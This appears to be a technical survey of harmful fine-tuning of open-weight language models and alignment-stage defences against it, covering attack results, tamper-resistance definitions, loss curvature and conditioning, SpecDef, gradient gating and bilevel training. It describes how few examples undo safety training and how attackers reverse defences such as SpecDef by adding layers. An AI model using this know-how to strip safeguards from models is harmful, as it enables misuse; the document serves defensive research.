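# Training language models to resist harmful fine-tuning: simulated attackers, two-level optimisation and the loss landscape

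## Fine-tuning attacks and defences installed before release

Harmful fine-tuning means training a released language model further on harmful examples, after which it complies with requests that its developer trained it to refuse, or regains knowledge that the developer had restricted. One family of defences tries to prevent this during the alignment stage, when the developer instils safe behaviour and nobody else can yet change the model. The developer simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model's weights so that a real attack progresses slowly, stalls, or ruins the model.

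### Training in brief

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is a number for how wrong those probabilities are: for each token of a training text, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

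θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. How quickly the loss falls depends on its slope and curvature around θ.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δθ to the weights:

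minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is a user's request, sᵢ the standing instructions that precede it, and aᵢ the answer that the trainer wants. The formula is indifferent to what the answers contain. With refusals as the aᵢ it describes a simple form of safety training, and with harmful answers it describes an attack. So three losses matter in what follows: the harmful loss (prediction error on harmful answers), which the attacker lowers; the safe-response loss (error on refusals and other safe answers to harmful requests), which the defender wants to stay low after an attack; and the capability loss, the error on ordinary tasks.

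Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, but a cheaper variant called LoRA freezes them and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536. LoRA therefore saves memory and money for anyone who fine-tunes a model, including attackers.

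Safety alignment is itself mostly fine-tuning. Developers train the model on examples of good answers (instruction tuning), then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The resulting model refuses harmful requests as long as nobody changes its weights.

### What ten examples could do

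Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could make safety-trained chat models comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's paid interface, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download, on 10, 50 or 100 pairs of harmful requests and answers. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data, thirty from each of eleven prohibited categories, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5. After ten examples, the share of replies graded 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. After a hundred, it reached 91.8% and 80.0% respectively. The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama-2.

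Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models less safe, though to a lesser degree. One pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions, raised the share of replies given the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had changed the models only superficially. They inferred this from the speed of the attack, and the inference is plausible because five steps seem too few to teach a model much that it did not already know.

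Newer models without a special defence do not seem to resist these attacks any better than those older ones. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, repeated the ten-example test on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both from 2024. After plain LoRA fine-tuning, the models complied with between 68% and 75% of the harmful requests in three standard test sets. The requests and grading differ from those of 2023, so the percentages do not show whether models have become more or less fragile. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched many settings of each attack for the worst outcome. Every undefended model of 7 to 8 billion weights that they tried, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, ended with a harmfulness score between 0.86 and 0.90 out of 1. Size gave no protection, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after an attack with 64 examples.

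OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used further training to reduce the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its general abilities intact. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, so the result shows that this is possible, but not whether ten examples would be enough. None of these tests covers the largest open-weight models of 2026. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also reports that harmful fine-tuning generally still undoes ordinary safeguards within dozens of steps.

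### Who runs the training

The two models of 2023 represented rather different situations. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of access an attacker may have. The two that matter most here are uploading data to a fine-tuning service and holding the weights.

In a fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights and runs the training. A customer uploads examples and can then use the tuned model. Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of passes over the data. An attacker therefore has to put harmful examples in the upload, perhaps among many harmless ones. The provider can screen the data, mix in refusals of its own, test the tuned model and monitor how customers use it, but some attacks still get through. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the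 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that received the worst grade fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% before fine-tuning. They also undid the safety training of both models they tested with ten examples that none of their content filters flagged. Even then, the provider can withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful.

Developers lose that position when they release a model's weights. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, describes such a model as a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall. Users can switch off any filter that comes with it, and the developer cannot see what they do. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In 2025 OpenAI reverted an update of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm.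 It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. An attacker with the file also chooses the data, the training method and the number of steps, and can start again from a clean copy whenever an attempt fails. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accordingly treats malicious fine-tuning as something that a rigorous assessment of an open release should test.

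This determines which defences are relevant, because those that act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards need the cooperation of whoever runs the training. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's RefusalGuard, for example, freezes the model, trains small modules that edit its internal activations, and penalises edits along the directions that carry refusal. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, models trained this way complied with at most 3% of harmful requests. A fine-tuning service could impose this method on all its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights and wants to remove the refusals will use plain LoRA instead.

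An openly released model carries only the safeguards that its developer has already built into the weights. Hossain and colleagues therefore regard alignment-stage defences as the ones that remain relevant after release. Filtering hazardous text out of the original training data also still helps, since a model that never learned something has less to regain, but it involves no simulated attack.

Several alignment-stage methods were nevertheless designed for fine-tuning services, such as Booster and T-Vaccine, which aim to reduce the effect of a modest share of harmful data in a customer's upload. Hossain and colleagues note that several defences were designed against weaker attackers than the open-weight case allows, and they built a reduced attack for comparison, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. Resistance to such an attack is useful to a provider, who controls the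 length of the training and can screen the upload, but it is little evidence of protection for open weights, where every example may be harmful and the attacker can train for as long as they can afford.

### Tamper resistance within a budget

For the open-weight case Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, supply the definition that most later work follows in some form. The developer releases weights θ. An attack a turns them into new weights a(θ), and the attacker can afford only some set of attacks, those within a budget B. Written strictly, the safeguard is tamper-resistant if

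S(a(θ)) ≥ s for every attack a within B, and C(θ) ≥ c

where S measures safety, C measures general ability, and s and c are the levels that the defender demands. Tamirisa and colleagues put the first condition a little more loosely, as high safety across a broad range of strong attacks. Their wording is closer to what a test can deliver, because nobody can run every attack; they ran up to 26. A measured resistance is thus only provisional, since the next attack may bring it down.

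The second condition rules out a trivial solution, in which a developer overwrites the weights with random noise. The resulting model would be useless, but it would pass the first condition for any ordinary budget, because it would know nothing hazardous and an attacker who fine-tuned it would effectively be training a model from scratch. Real defences can also gain some of their resistance by sacrificing general ability, so a safety score means little without a capability score beside it.

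An attacker also needs the model to stay capable, because a damaged model may agree to every request but give little practical help. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the model keeps at least 90% of its previous score on a test of general knowledge. When they dropped that limit and searched only for the highest harmfulness score, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%.

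Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a claim of tamper resistance means little unless it states the attacker's budget. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit. They exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of what the original training cost, because those attackers could train an unsafeguarded model of their own. Wallace and colleagues consider a far larger budget, with an attacker who has millions of dollars. Steps, examples, computation and money are also hard to convert into one another, so two defences that both resist "fine-tuning" may have faced attacks of very different strength.

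A single result at one attack budget also hides how much effort the attack required. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) makes this point about attacks that work through prompts and leave the weights unchanged. It notes that two models may both fall to every attack in a test even though one took ten times as much effort to break. The same applies to fine-tuning. If a model complies with every request after 500 steps, it matters to the defender whether it stopped refusing at step 5 or at step 450, and finding out requires measurements at several points during the attack.

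### What the tests measure

Five measures recur in the experiments on these defences.

| Measure | What it records | What the defender wants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful test requests with which the model complies, usually as another model judges it | Low after the attack |
| StrongREJECT | Score from 0 to 1 for each reply to a harmful request, for compliance, specificity and convincingness | Low after the attack |
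| WMDP | Accuracy on 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity | Near 25% after the attack, the level of chance |
| MMLU | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects; MMLU-Pro is a harder version | High in the released model |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation over several turns, as a language model grades it | High in the released model |

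WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It is a proxy because its questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, on the assumption that a model without this related knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge itself. Researchers who use WMDP to test a safeguard usually check general ability with MMLU, or with the parts of it outside the restricted subject.

Attack success rate and StrongREJECT mainly measure a model's willingness to answer harmful requests, while WMDP measures knowledge, which a model can have but refuse to share. In tests by Wallace and colleagues, the released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of open-ended biology questions because it refused to answer. After training that removed the refusals and added practice in biology, it scored above the human experts. StrongREJECT also partly measures ability, since a vague or unconvincing answer scores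 lower than a good one. Hossain and colleagues found higher scores after attacks on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models than after attacks on the corresponding base models. Refusal rates were similar, and the difference seemed to come from better answers.

Two possible aims for a defence differ in whether an attacked model keeps its general ability. Anchoring tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at all, so that it still refuses harmful requests and remains good at ordinary tasks. Self-destruction lets the harmful training proceed but makes it destroy the model's general ability, so that the attacker gets a model that may comply but can do little.

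## How slope, curvature and conditioning set the speed of an attack

An attacker who fine-tunes a released model is in effect running gradient descent on the harmful loss. The speed of that descent depends on the shape of the loss around the released weights, and the developer chooses those weights.

### The harmful loss near the released weights

Let θ be the released weights, L_h the harmful loss and d a small change to the weights. To second order,

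L_h(θ + d) ≈ L_h(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient of the harmful loss at θ. H is the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes as the weights move. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η makes d = −ηg, so the harmful loss changes by about

−η‖g‖² + ½ η² gᵀHg

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, or the slope. The first term is the attacker's gain from following the slope, and the second is the part of it that curvature takes back when the step overshoots. If σ_max is the largest curvature in any direction, every step with η below 2/σ_max lowers the loss, while a larger step may raise it. The most sharply curved direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the others.

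A defender can try to alter the height L_h(θ), the slope, the curvature, or the condition number κ = σ_max/σ_min, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Raising the height alone does little. Ordinary safety training already makes harmful answers improbable, yet Qi and colleagues undid much of it in Llama-2 with five gradient steps. The form of the loss helps explain this. A language model gives each possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the attacker's target token has probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1, which is close to −1 when p is close to zero. An improbable answer therefore produces a large gradient on the scores, and a defender who wants a small gradient on the weights has to make the scores less sensitive to the weights.

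The same step also changes the other losses. To first order, the capability loss changes by −η g_cᵀg, where g_c is its gradient. If g_c and g point in opposing directions, each step that lowers the harmful loss raises the capability loss, which is what self-destruction methods aim for.

### Two kinds of flatness

Researchers often describe a defended model as lying in a flat region, but they may mean either of two losses.

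Some use "flat" to mean that the safe-response loss stays low at θ + d for every change d of length up to ρ, so that refusals survive any movement of the weights within that distance. Sharpness-aware training aims for this by training the model under the worst small change to its weights. The harmful loss may still slope steeply within that distance, giving the attacker a clear direction to follow. The protection then lasts until the weights have moved by ρ. Each step moves them by η‖g‖, so a higher learning rate η takes them past ρ sooner.

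Others mean that the harmful loss should be flat at a high value, so that the attacker's gradient carries almost no signal. TAR, Booster and the alignment stage of Antibody have been associated with this aim. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measures departure from flatness as L_h(θ) minus the lowest harmful loss within distance ρ of θ, which is the most an attacker could reduce the loss by moving that far. The value must be high because the harmful loss is also flat at its minimum, where the model complies with everything.

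The two properties overlap. Suppose the model starts its reply with a refusal with probability 0.99 everywhere within ρ. The first token of a harmful answer then has probability at most 0.01, so its loss cannot fall below 4.6 in that region. But the loss could still fall from 12 to 4.6, which would give the attacker a usable gradient.

A plateau in the harmful loss may also end. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sketch an attack that makes little progress at first, then reaches a steeper region of the loss landscape, where the harmful loss drops. They offer this as one possible mechanism and note that TAR's refusal objective does not necessarily flatten the harmful loss.

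### An example with two weights

Consider a loss with only two weights,

L(x, y) = ½ (x² + 0.01y²)

and an attack that starts at (1, 1) and heads for the minimum at (0, 0). The curvature is 1 along x and 0.01 along y, so κ = 100. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 0.01η. The table compares this loss with a uniformly flattened one, in which both curvatures are 0.01.

| Curvatures along x and y | Learning rate | Steps until both weights are below 1% of their starting size |
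|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.01 | 1 | 459 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 1.98, the best fixed rate | 231 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 1 | 459 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

At learning rate 1 the two losses look equally resistant. On the flattened loss, the attacker can raise the rate to 100 and finish in one step. On the badly conditioned loss, that rate would multiply x by −99 at every step, and any fixed rate above 2 makes x grow in magnitude. Uniform flattening therefore gives no protection against an attacker who tries several learning rates, but poor conditioning slows plain gradient descent even at the best learning rate.

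Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, varied the learning rate in attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models from which earlier methods had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Against the model treated with TAR, one of these methods, about 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raised accuracy on the biology part of WMDP to only 31%. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ the model passed 60% after about 126 steps, and at 10⁻⁵ after about 66. We would expect this pattern if TAR had flattened the loss, but it does not prove that TAR did so, since higher learning rates also speed up attacks on undefended models. A defence tested at a single low learning rate can therefore look much stronger than it is.

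Poor conditioning has its own weakness as a defence, which the step counts don't show. At (1, 1) the loss is 0.505, nearly all of it from x. One step at rate 1 reduces the loss by 99%, to 0.0049, and the remaining 458 steps only bring y close to zero. An attacker who needs a lower loss, but not the exact minimum, is practically finished after the first step.

If the attack starts at (0.01, 1) instead, the slope is about 70 times smaller, and a 99% fall in the loss takes 229 steps at rate 1. The attacker still can't use a fixed rate above 2, because any error along the steep x direction would grow. The defence works here because the starting slope is small and the condition number is also high.

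A quadratic is only a local model. In a neural network, the gradient and the Hessian change as the weights move, and the Hessian usually has directions of zero or negative curvature, which make the simple condition number infinite or meaningless. Attackers also rarely use plain gradient descent. The usual optimisers for fine-tuning, Adam and AdamW, adjust the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Separate step sizes can remove the effect of bad conditioning in simple cases. With learning rates of 1 for x and 100 for y, the badly conditioned example reaches its minimum in one step. Adam and AdamW correct the problem only in part, because the steep directions of a real network generally mix many weights, but results about plain gradient descent still do not automatically apply to them.

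### Making the harmful task ill-conditioned

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, turned the condition number into a training objective. They analyse a restricted attack called linear probing, in which the attacker freezes the released network and trains only a linear layer w on the features that it produces. If the network is a single matrix θ and the loss is squared error, the Hessian with respect to w is

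H_h(θ) = θᵀ K_h θ, with K_h = X_hᵀ X_h

where the rows of X_h are the harmful inputs. The harmful answers do not appear in this formula, so the defender needs only the inputs. The harmless task has a Hessian H_p(θ) of the same form. For a loss with positive curvature in every direction, a standard result limits how far the attacker's layer w_t can still be from the best one, w*, after t steps:

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

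Zheng and colleagues call a model immunised if its features make κ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw inputs, do not make it larger for the harmless task, and still allow good performance there. They minimise the sum of the ordinary harmless loss and two penalties:

R_ill(H_h) = 1 / (‖H_h‖_F²/2k − σ_min²/2)

R_well(H_p) = σ_max²/2 − ‖H_p‖_F²/2p

Here ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values, k is the number of nonzero singular values, and p is the size of the matrix. For these Hessians, the singular values are the curvatures. Minimising R_ill moves the smallest harmful curvature away from the average, while minimising R_well moves the largest harmless curvature towards it.

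The guarantee covers each penalty separately. If the relevant extreme singular value is unique and the step is small enough, an update on R_ill always raises the harmful condition number, and an update on R_well always lowers the harmless one. Zheng and colleagues note that this may no longer hold when training combines both penalties with the ordinary loss. No θ can succeed if the harmful and harmless inputs vary along the same directions in the same order of importance. That seems a serious obstacle for language models, because harmful and harmless text have so much in common.

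In Zheng and colleagues' test on house-price data, immunisation multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 19 and the harmless task's by 0.053. They report the ratio of these two factors, about 356, but on a logarithmic scale half of that effect comes from making the harmless task easier, which does not hinder an attacker. They also tested two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using recognition of car models or countries as the harmful task. The harmful task's condition number rose 2.4 to 3.3 times in ResNet18 and 8 to 21 times in a vision transformer. ResNet18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 62.4% or 65.0%, depending on which harmful task was used, while the transformer's rose slightly.

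The number of steps in the bound grows roughly in proportion to κ, so these factors would mean an attack needs about 2 to 21 times as many steps. This applies only to linear probing, because an attacker who trains the whole network also changes θ, which changes the features whose conditioning the defender worked to set.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, raise a more basic objection. The bound above is an upper limit on the attacker's remaining distance, and a limit that shrinks slowly does not prevent the attack from going fast. They derive a lower limit on the harmful loss that remains. For small learning rates it has the form

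L(θ_{t+1}) − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁺¹ (L(θ₀) − L*) − c Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁻ⁱ ‖∇L(θᵢ)‖²

where L* is the minimum and c is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and the smallest curvature. A large κ keeps the first term from shrinking, but large gradients along the way can cancel it. The defender therefore needs small gradients as well as poor conditioning, as in the example that started at (0.01, 1). The proof again assumes positive curvature everywhere, which language models do not satisfy.

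The BECON method pursues both aims. It takes one normalised harmful step of length ρ, to θ − ρg/‖g‖, and penalises the resulting fall in the harmful loss, which is about ρ‖g‖ when ρ is small. Within each batch, it gives most weight to the examples whose loss changes most. To influence the conditioning without computing a Hessian, it splits a batch of harmful examples into groups and uses the squared length of each group's gradient as an indicator of curvature. It then raises the largest of these values and lowers the smallest.

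These aims seem to conflict somewhat, since one part of the objective shrinks harmful gradients while another enlarges the gradient of one group. The bound also depends on the gradients at every point of the attack, whereas the penalty accounts for only one short step from the released weights. A plateau that ends after a few steps would satisfy the training objective without producing the slow attack that the theory describes.

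### Deforming the weights without changing the model

In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues propose changing the curvature by editing the weight matrices directly. This locks the model against all further training, including harmless training. They compare such locks to digital rights management, which anti-circumvention law supports.

Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again. Replacing these factors with 1,000 and 0.001 leaves the output the same. Before the replacement, adding 0.001 to the second factor changed the output by 0.1%, but now it doubles the output. Adding 0.001 to the first factor now changes the output by only one part in a million. Both factors share one learning rate, and any rate low enough to keep the second stable barely changes the first.

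For a full network, Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss satisfies

σ₁(H) ≥ σ_r(A) · σ₁(W) · σ_s(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

W is one of the weight matrices, and σ₁(W) is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. A and C contain the contributions from the rest of the network, and the angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure how well the main directions of these matrices line up. As long as the other factors are not close to zero, increasing σ₁(W) increases the curvature. Poor alignment weakens the bound, so the defender may have to change more layers or more singular values.

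The algorithm, SpecDef, picks a few layers, multiplies the largest singular values of each by a factor α, and inserts a linear layer that reverses the scaling. It runs once before release and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. The scaling is intended to increase curvature, which forces the attacker to use a smaller learning rate. Many language models stop learning below a rate of about 10⁻⁶ because the updates become numerically ineffective. If α is large enough, every learning rate high enough to train the model makes training diverge.

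Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B after the unlearning method ELM had reduced its biological knowledge. They multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by α, then attacked the model with AdamW three times at each of five learning rates. An attack ended when the model passed 60% on the biology questions or when its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) doubled. They counted a doubling as a success for the defence. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60% within 20 to 120 steps. With α = 10,000, every attack made the model diverge, usually within about ten steps. When the model was not attacked, SpecDef changed its scores on four general tests by at most one percentage point, even at α = 1 billion.

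The theory predicts slow convergence, but these attacks broke the model instead. The measured protection is therefore closer to self-destruction triggered by any fine-tuning, harmful or not.

Smaller multipliers can help the attacker. In harmful fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the undefended Llama model took about 293 steps to pass a harmfulness score of 0.6. With α = 1,000 it took about 33, although the model's perplexity also doubled in at least one of the three runs. Rosati and colleagues explain that the deformation enlarges gradients, which speeds up adaptive optimisers until the steps become unstable. Every run at every learning rate diverged only at α = 1 million. Three optimisers that account for curvature or the geometry of the weight matrices also failed to overcome the defence. Muon, the most successful of the three, worked at α = 1,000 but diverged in every run at 100,000.

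### How cheaply an attacker can restore the speed

Rosati and colleagues concede that SpecDef is not secure against an attacker who knows about it and reverses it. They also prove that hiding the deformation better would not help much.

Their first result concerns feed-forward networks with bounded inputs, in which the activation functions and their first two derivatives amplify their inputs little or not at all. In such a network, a change that preserves the model's outputs can raise the largest curvature without limit only by altering the weight matrices. They extend this result to common architectures under further technical conditions, for example on how normalisation layers behave.

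The second result bounds the number of layers an attacker needs to add to undo such a change. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the network's n weight matrices. An attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k), without altering what the model computes, by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers. With M = 1 million and k = 3, the largest singular value falls to 100. The model grows linearly with k, but the k that the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M, so a defender who squares the multiplier only doubles k.

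Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with one deformed layer followed this pattern. Learning was restored by one additional layer at α = 10⁵, two at 10⁶ and three at 10⁹, and the model then passed 60% on the biology questions in 130 steps or fewer. Undoing the deformation of nearly all layers takes more resources, because moderate stretching compounds from layer to layer. For SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, it took roughly four times as many weights at α = 10⁵ and ten times as many at 10⁷. At 10⁷, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a single consumer graphics card can still handle. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, a tenfold increase in weights would prevent many more people from running the attack.

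Rosati and colleagues conclude that every defence which works by maximising convergence time is open to this attack. The two theorems cover only defences that leave the model's outputs intact and work by raising the curvature, so the broader claim also depends on ruling out two other ways of slowing an attack. A defender might place the model in a high-loss minimum from which gradient descent cannot escape, but such minima are rare and computationally intractable to find, and noisy training can escape them. Or the defender might increase the distance between the released weights and the attacker's goal, but fine-tuning usually starts close to its goal, and attempts to enlarge the distance have failed. These arguments from earlier research are reasonable but do not prove the claim. A model that never learned the hazardous material may well start further away. In the same tests, one trained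 on strongly filtered data took about 126 steps to pass 60% at the highest learning rate, against 66 for TAR, although the two had different base models.

The remaining uses of convergence-rate control are to keep people from removing safeguards by accident and to make attacks harder for people with little skill or computing power. Even these uses require a version that slows only harmful training, since SpecDef also prevents the harmless adaptation for which many people download open weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest tying the deformation to directions that harmful data uses, but they have not shown how. For security against determined attackers, they point to protections outside the weights, such as hardware attestation and functional encryption.

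### Setting the gradient to zero

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes this kind of protection. The attacker can train most of the weights but cannot remove, bypass or replace a small component that the provider has frozen, encrypted or fused with neighbouring computation. The paper discusses fusion theoretically and does not claim a finished version. The assumption fails for an ordinary downloaded model, because the attacker can edit everything.

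The component is a fixed layer after the last block of the network. It receives a hidden state h, the row of numbers by which the network represents a token at that point, and outputs

O(h) = (hWhᵀ) h

The provider runs a set of harmful examples through the model and looks for directions orthogonal to all of their hidden states, which form the states' common null space. If the columns of V are an orthonormal basis of that space, the layer's weight matrix is W = VVᵀ, and hW = 0 for every hidden state h from those examples. Each term in the gradient that this layer passes back contains hW or hWᵀ, so the gradient is zero and these examples do not update the earlier weights at any learning rate.

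A second fixed component restores the original hidden state, so the model behaves as before. It multiplies the output y by (yWyᵀ)^(−1/3), which exactly reverses the first layer unless hWhᵀ is zero. This is a problem for the mathematical account, because the inverse does not exist where the gradient would vanish exactly. Everywhere else, the two components together leave h unchanged and therefore, by the chain rule, the gradient too. In practice, Huang and colleagues therefore compute r(h) = ‖hW‖/‖h‖ and set the gradient to zero whenever r(h) is at or below a threshold τ. The protection in their tests comes from this rule, which acts during training and is not part of the function the model computes.

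They tested Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful requests, with an attacker who trained the last five blocks. On one of the sets, JailbreakBench, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 74% for the undefended Llama model but stayed at 1% for the protected one. In all six combinations of model and data, the protected model's attack success rate was the same after the attack as before it.

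That result confirms that the gate works as built, but it is weak evidence about data the provider has not seen. The provider had set τ high enough to block every example in a reference set that included all the attacker's training data, so every gradient was zero and the weights did not change. Huang and colleagues found that other harmful examples from the same source tended to have lower r(h) than safe ones, so some protection should extend to them. They also found that if a few harmful examples from other sources get past the gate, sufficiently large updates can break it.

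A strict threshold also blocks some harmless training. All safe examples passed in four of the six combinations, but on BeaverTails, the hardest set, only 79% passed for Qwen and 69% for Llama. An exact common null space exists for only tens of harmful examples. An approximate one covers more, but as their number grows, the values of r(h) for harmful and safe examples begin to overlap, so a fixed threshold can no longer separate them reliably.

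## Training against a simulated fine-tuner: the two-level problem and its first algorithms

The slope and curvature of the loss at the released weights describe only the start of a fine-tuning attack, while simulating the attack also shows where it ends. Repeatedly adjusting the starting weights in response is a form of adversarial training in which the adversary is a training run.

### The two-level problem

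Let θ₀ = θ be the weights that the developer would release. A simulated attacker takes K steps on the harmful loss,

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η ∇L_h(θ_k), for k = 0, …, K − 1

and the defender solves

minimise over θ: L_d(θ) − μ L_h(θ_K)

L_d is the loss on the desired task, which for a general language model is the capability loss. μ sets the weight of resistance relative to ability. The problem has two levels because θ_K is the result of an optimisation that starts from θ. The inner loop runs the attack and the outer loop updates θ. In practice the defender averages over several attacks with different data and settings.

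*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a stricter objective than the weighted sum. It maximises the restricted task's loss after fine-tuning while allowing the original task's loss to rise by at most a fixed tolerance. The paper then replaces this constraint with a weighted sum, which is easier to optimise. No value of μ guarantees a particular level of ability, so the developer has to measure ability afterwards.

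The objective also covers only the first K steps of an attack. Any resistance to longer attacks has to come from generalisation, and only tests can show whether that resistance exists.

### MAML with its aim reversed

The two loops come from research with the opposite goal. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. For a collection of tasks with losses L₁, L₂ and so on, it solves

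minimise over θ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − η ∇Lᵢ(θ))

Each round samples some tasks. For each task, it takes one or a few gradient steps from the same θ and measures the adapted model's loss on fresh examples. The outer update changes θ to reduce these losses. Finn and colleagues describe the result as a model whose losses on new tasks are highly sensitive to small changes in the weights.

A defender uses the same method but reverses the sign of the loss for the harmful task, which makes the problem harder in two ways. First, MAML minimises a loss that cannot fall below zero, so it can stop once the loss is low, but the harmful loss has no upper limit and an optimiser can keep raising it indefinitely. Second, a short inner loop suits MAML because it aims for success after very few steps, while an attacker may take thousands of steps, far more than a defender can practically simulate at every update.

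A finding by Finn and colleagues gives some hope on this second point. Models they trained to perform well after a single step kept improving with further steps. The effect of a short inner loop may also extend beyond its length when the aim is to make learning slow rather than fast.

### The exact gradient and the first-order approximation

To update θ, the defender needs to know how the harmful loss at θ_K changes with θ₀. If θ_k moves slightly, θ_{k+1} moves by the same amount multiplied by

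I − ηH_k

where H_k is the Hessian of the harmful loss at θ_k and I is the identity matrix. The chain rule links the steps:

∇_{θ₀} L_h(θ_K) = (I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) ⋯ (I − ηH_{K−1}) ∇L_h(θ_K)

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) gives this product for MAML. If the defender scores the attacked model with a different loss from the one the attacker lowers, only the last gradient in the product changes.

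The first-order approximation drops the whole product and uses ∇L_h(θ_K) alone. Under this approximation, the attacker's steps are the same wherever the attack starts, so if the defender moves the starting point, the end point moves by exactly the same amount.

A one-dimensional example shows how wrong this can be. If L_h(x) = ½λx² and ηλ = 0.1, each attack step multiplies x by 0.9, so the product over K steps is 0.9ᴷ.

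| Attack steps K | True factor, 0.9ᴷ | Factor in the approximation | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.43 | 1 | 2.3 times |
| 64 | 0.0012 | 1 | about 850 times |

After 64 steps the attacker has almost reached the minimum, so the starting point hardly matters and the exact gradient is close to zero. The approximate gradient is far larger, and a defender who relied on it would expect a change in the starting point to remain in full after the attack.

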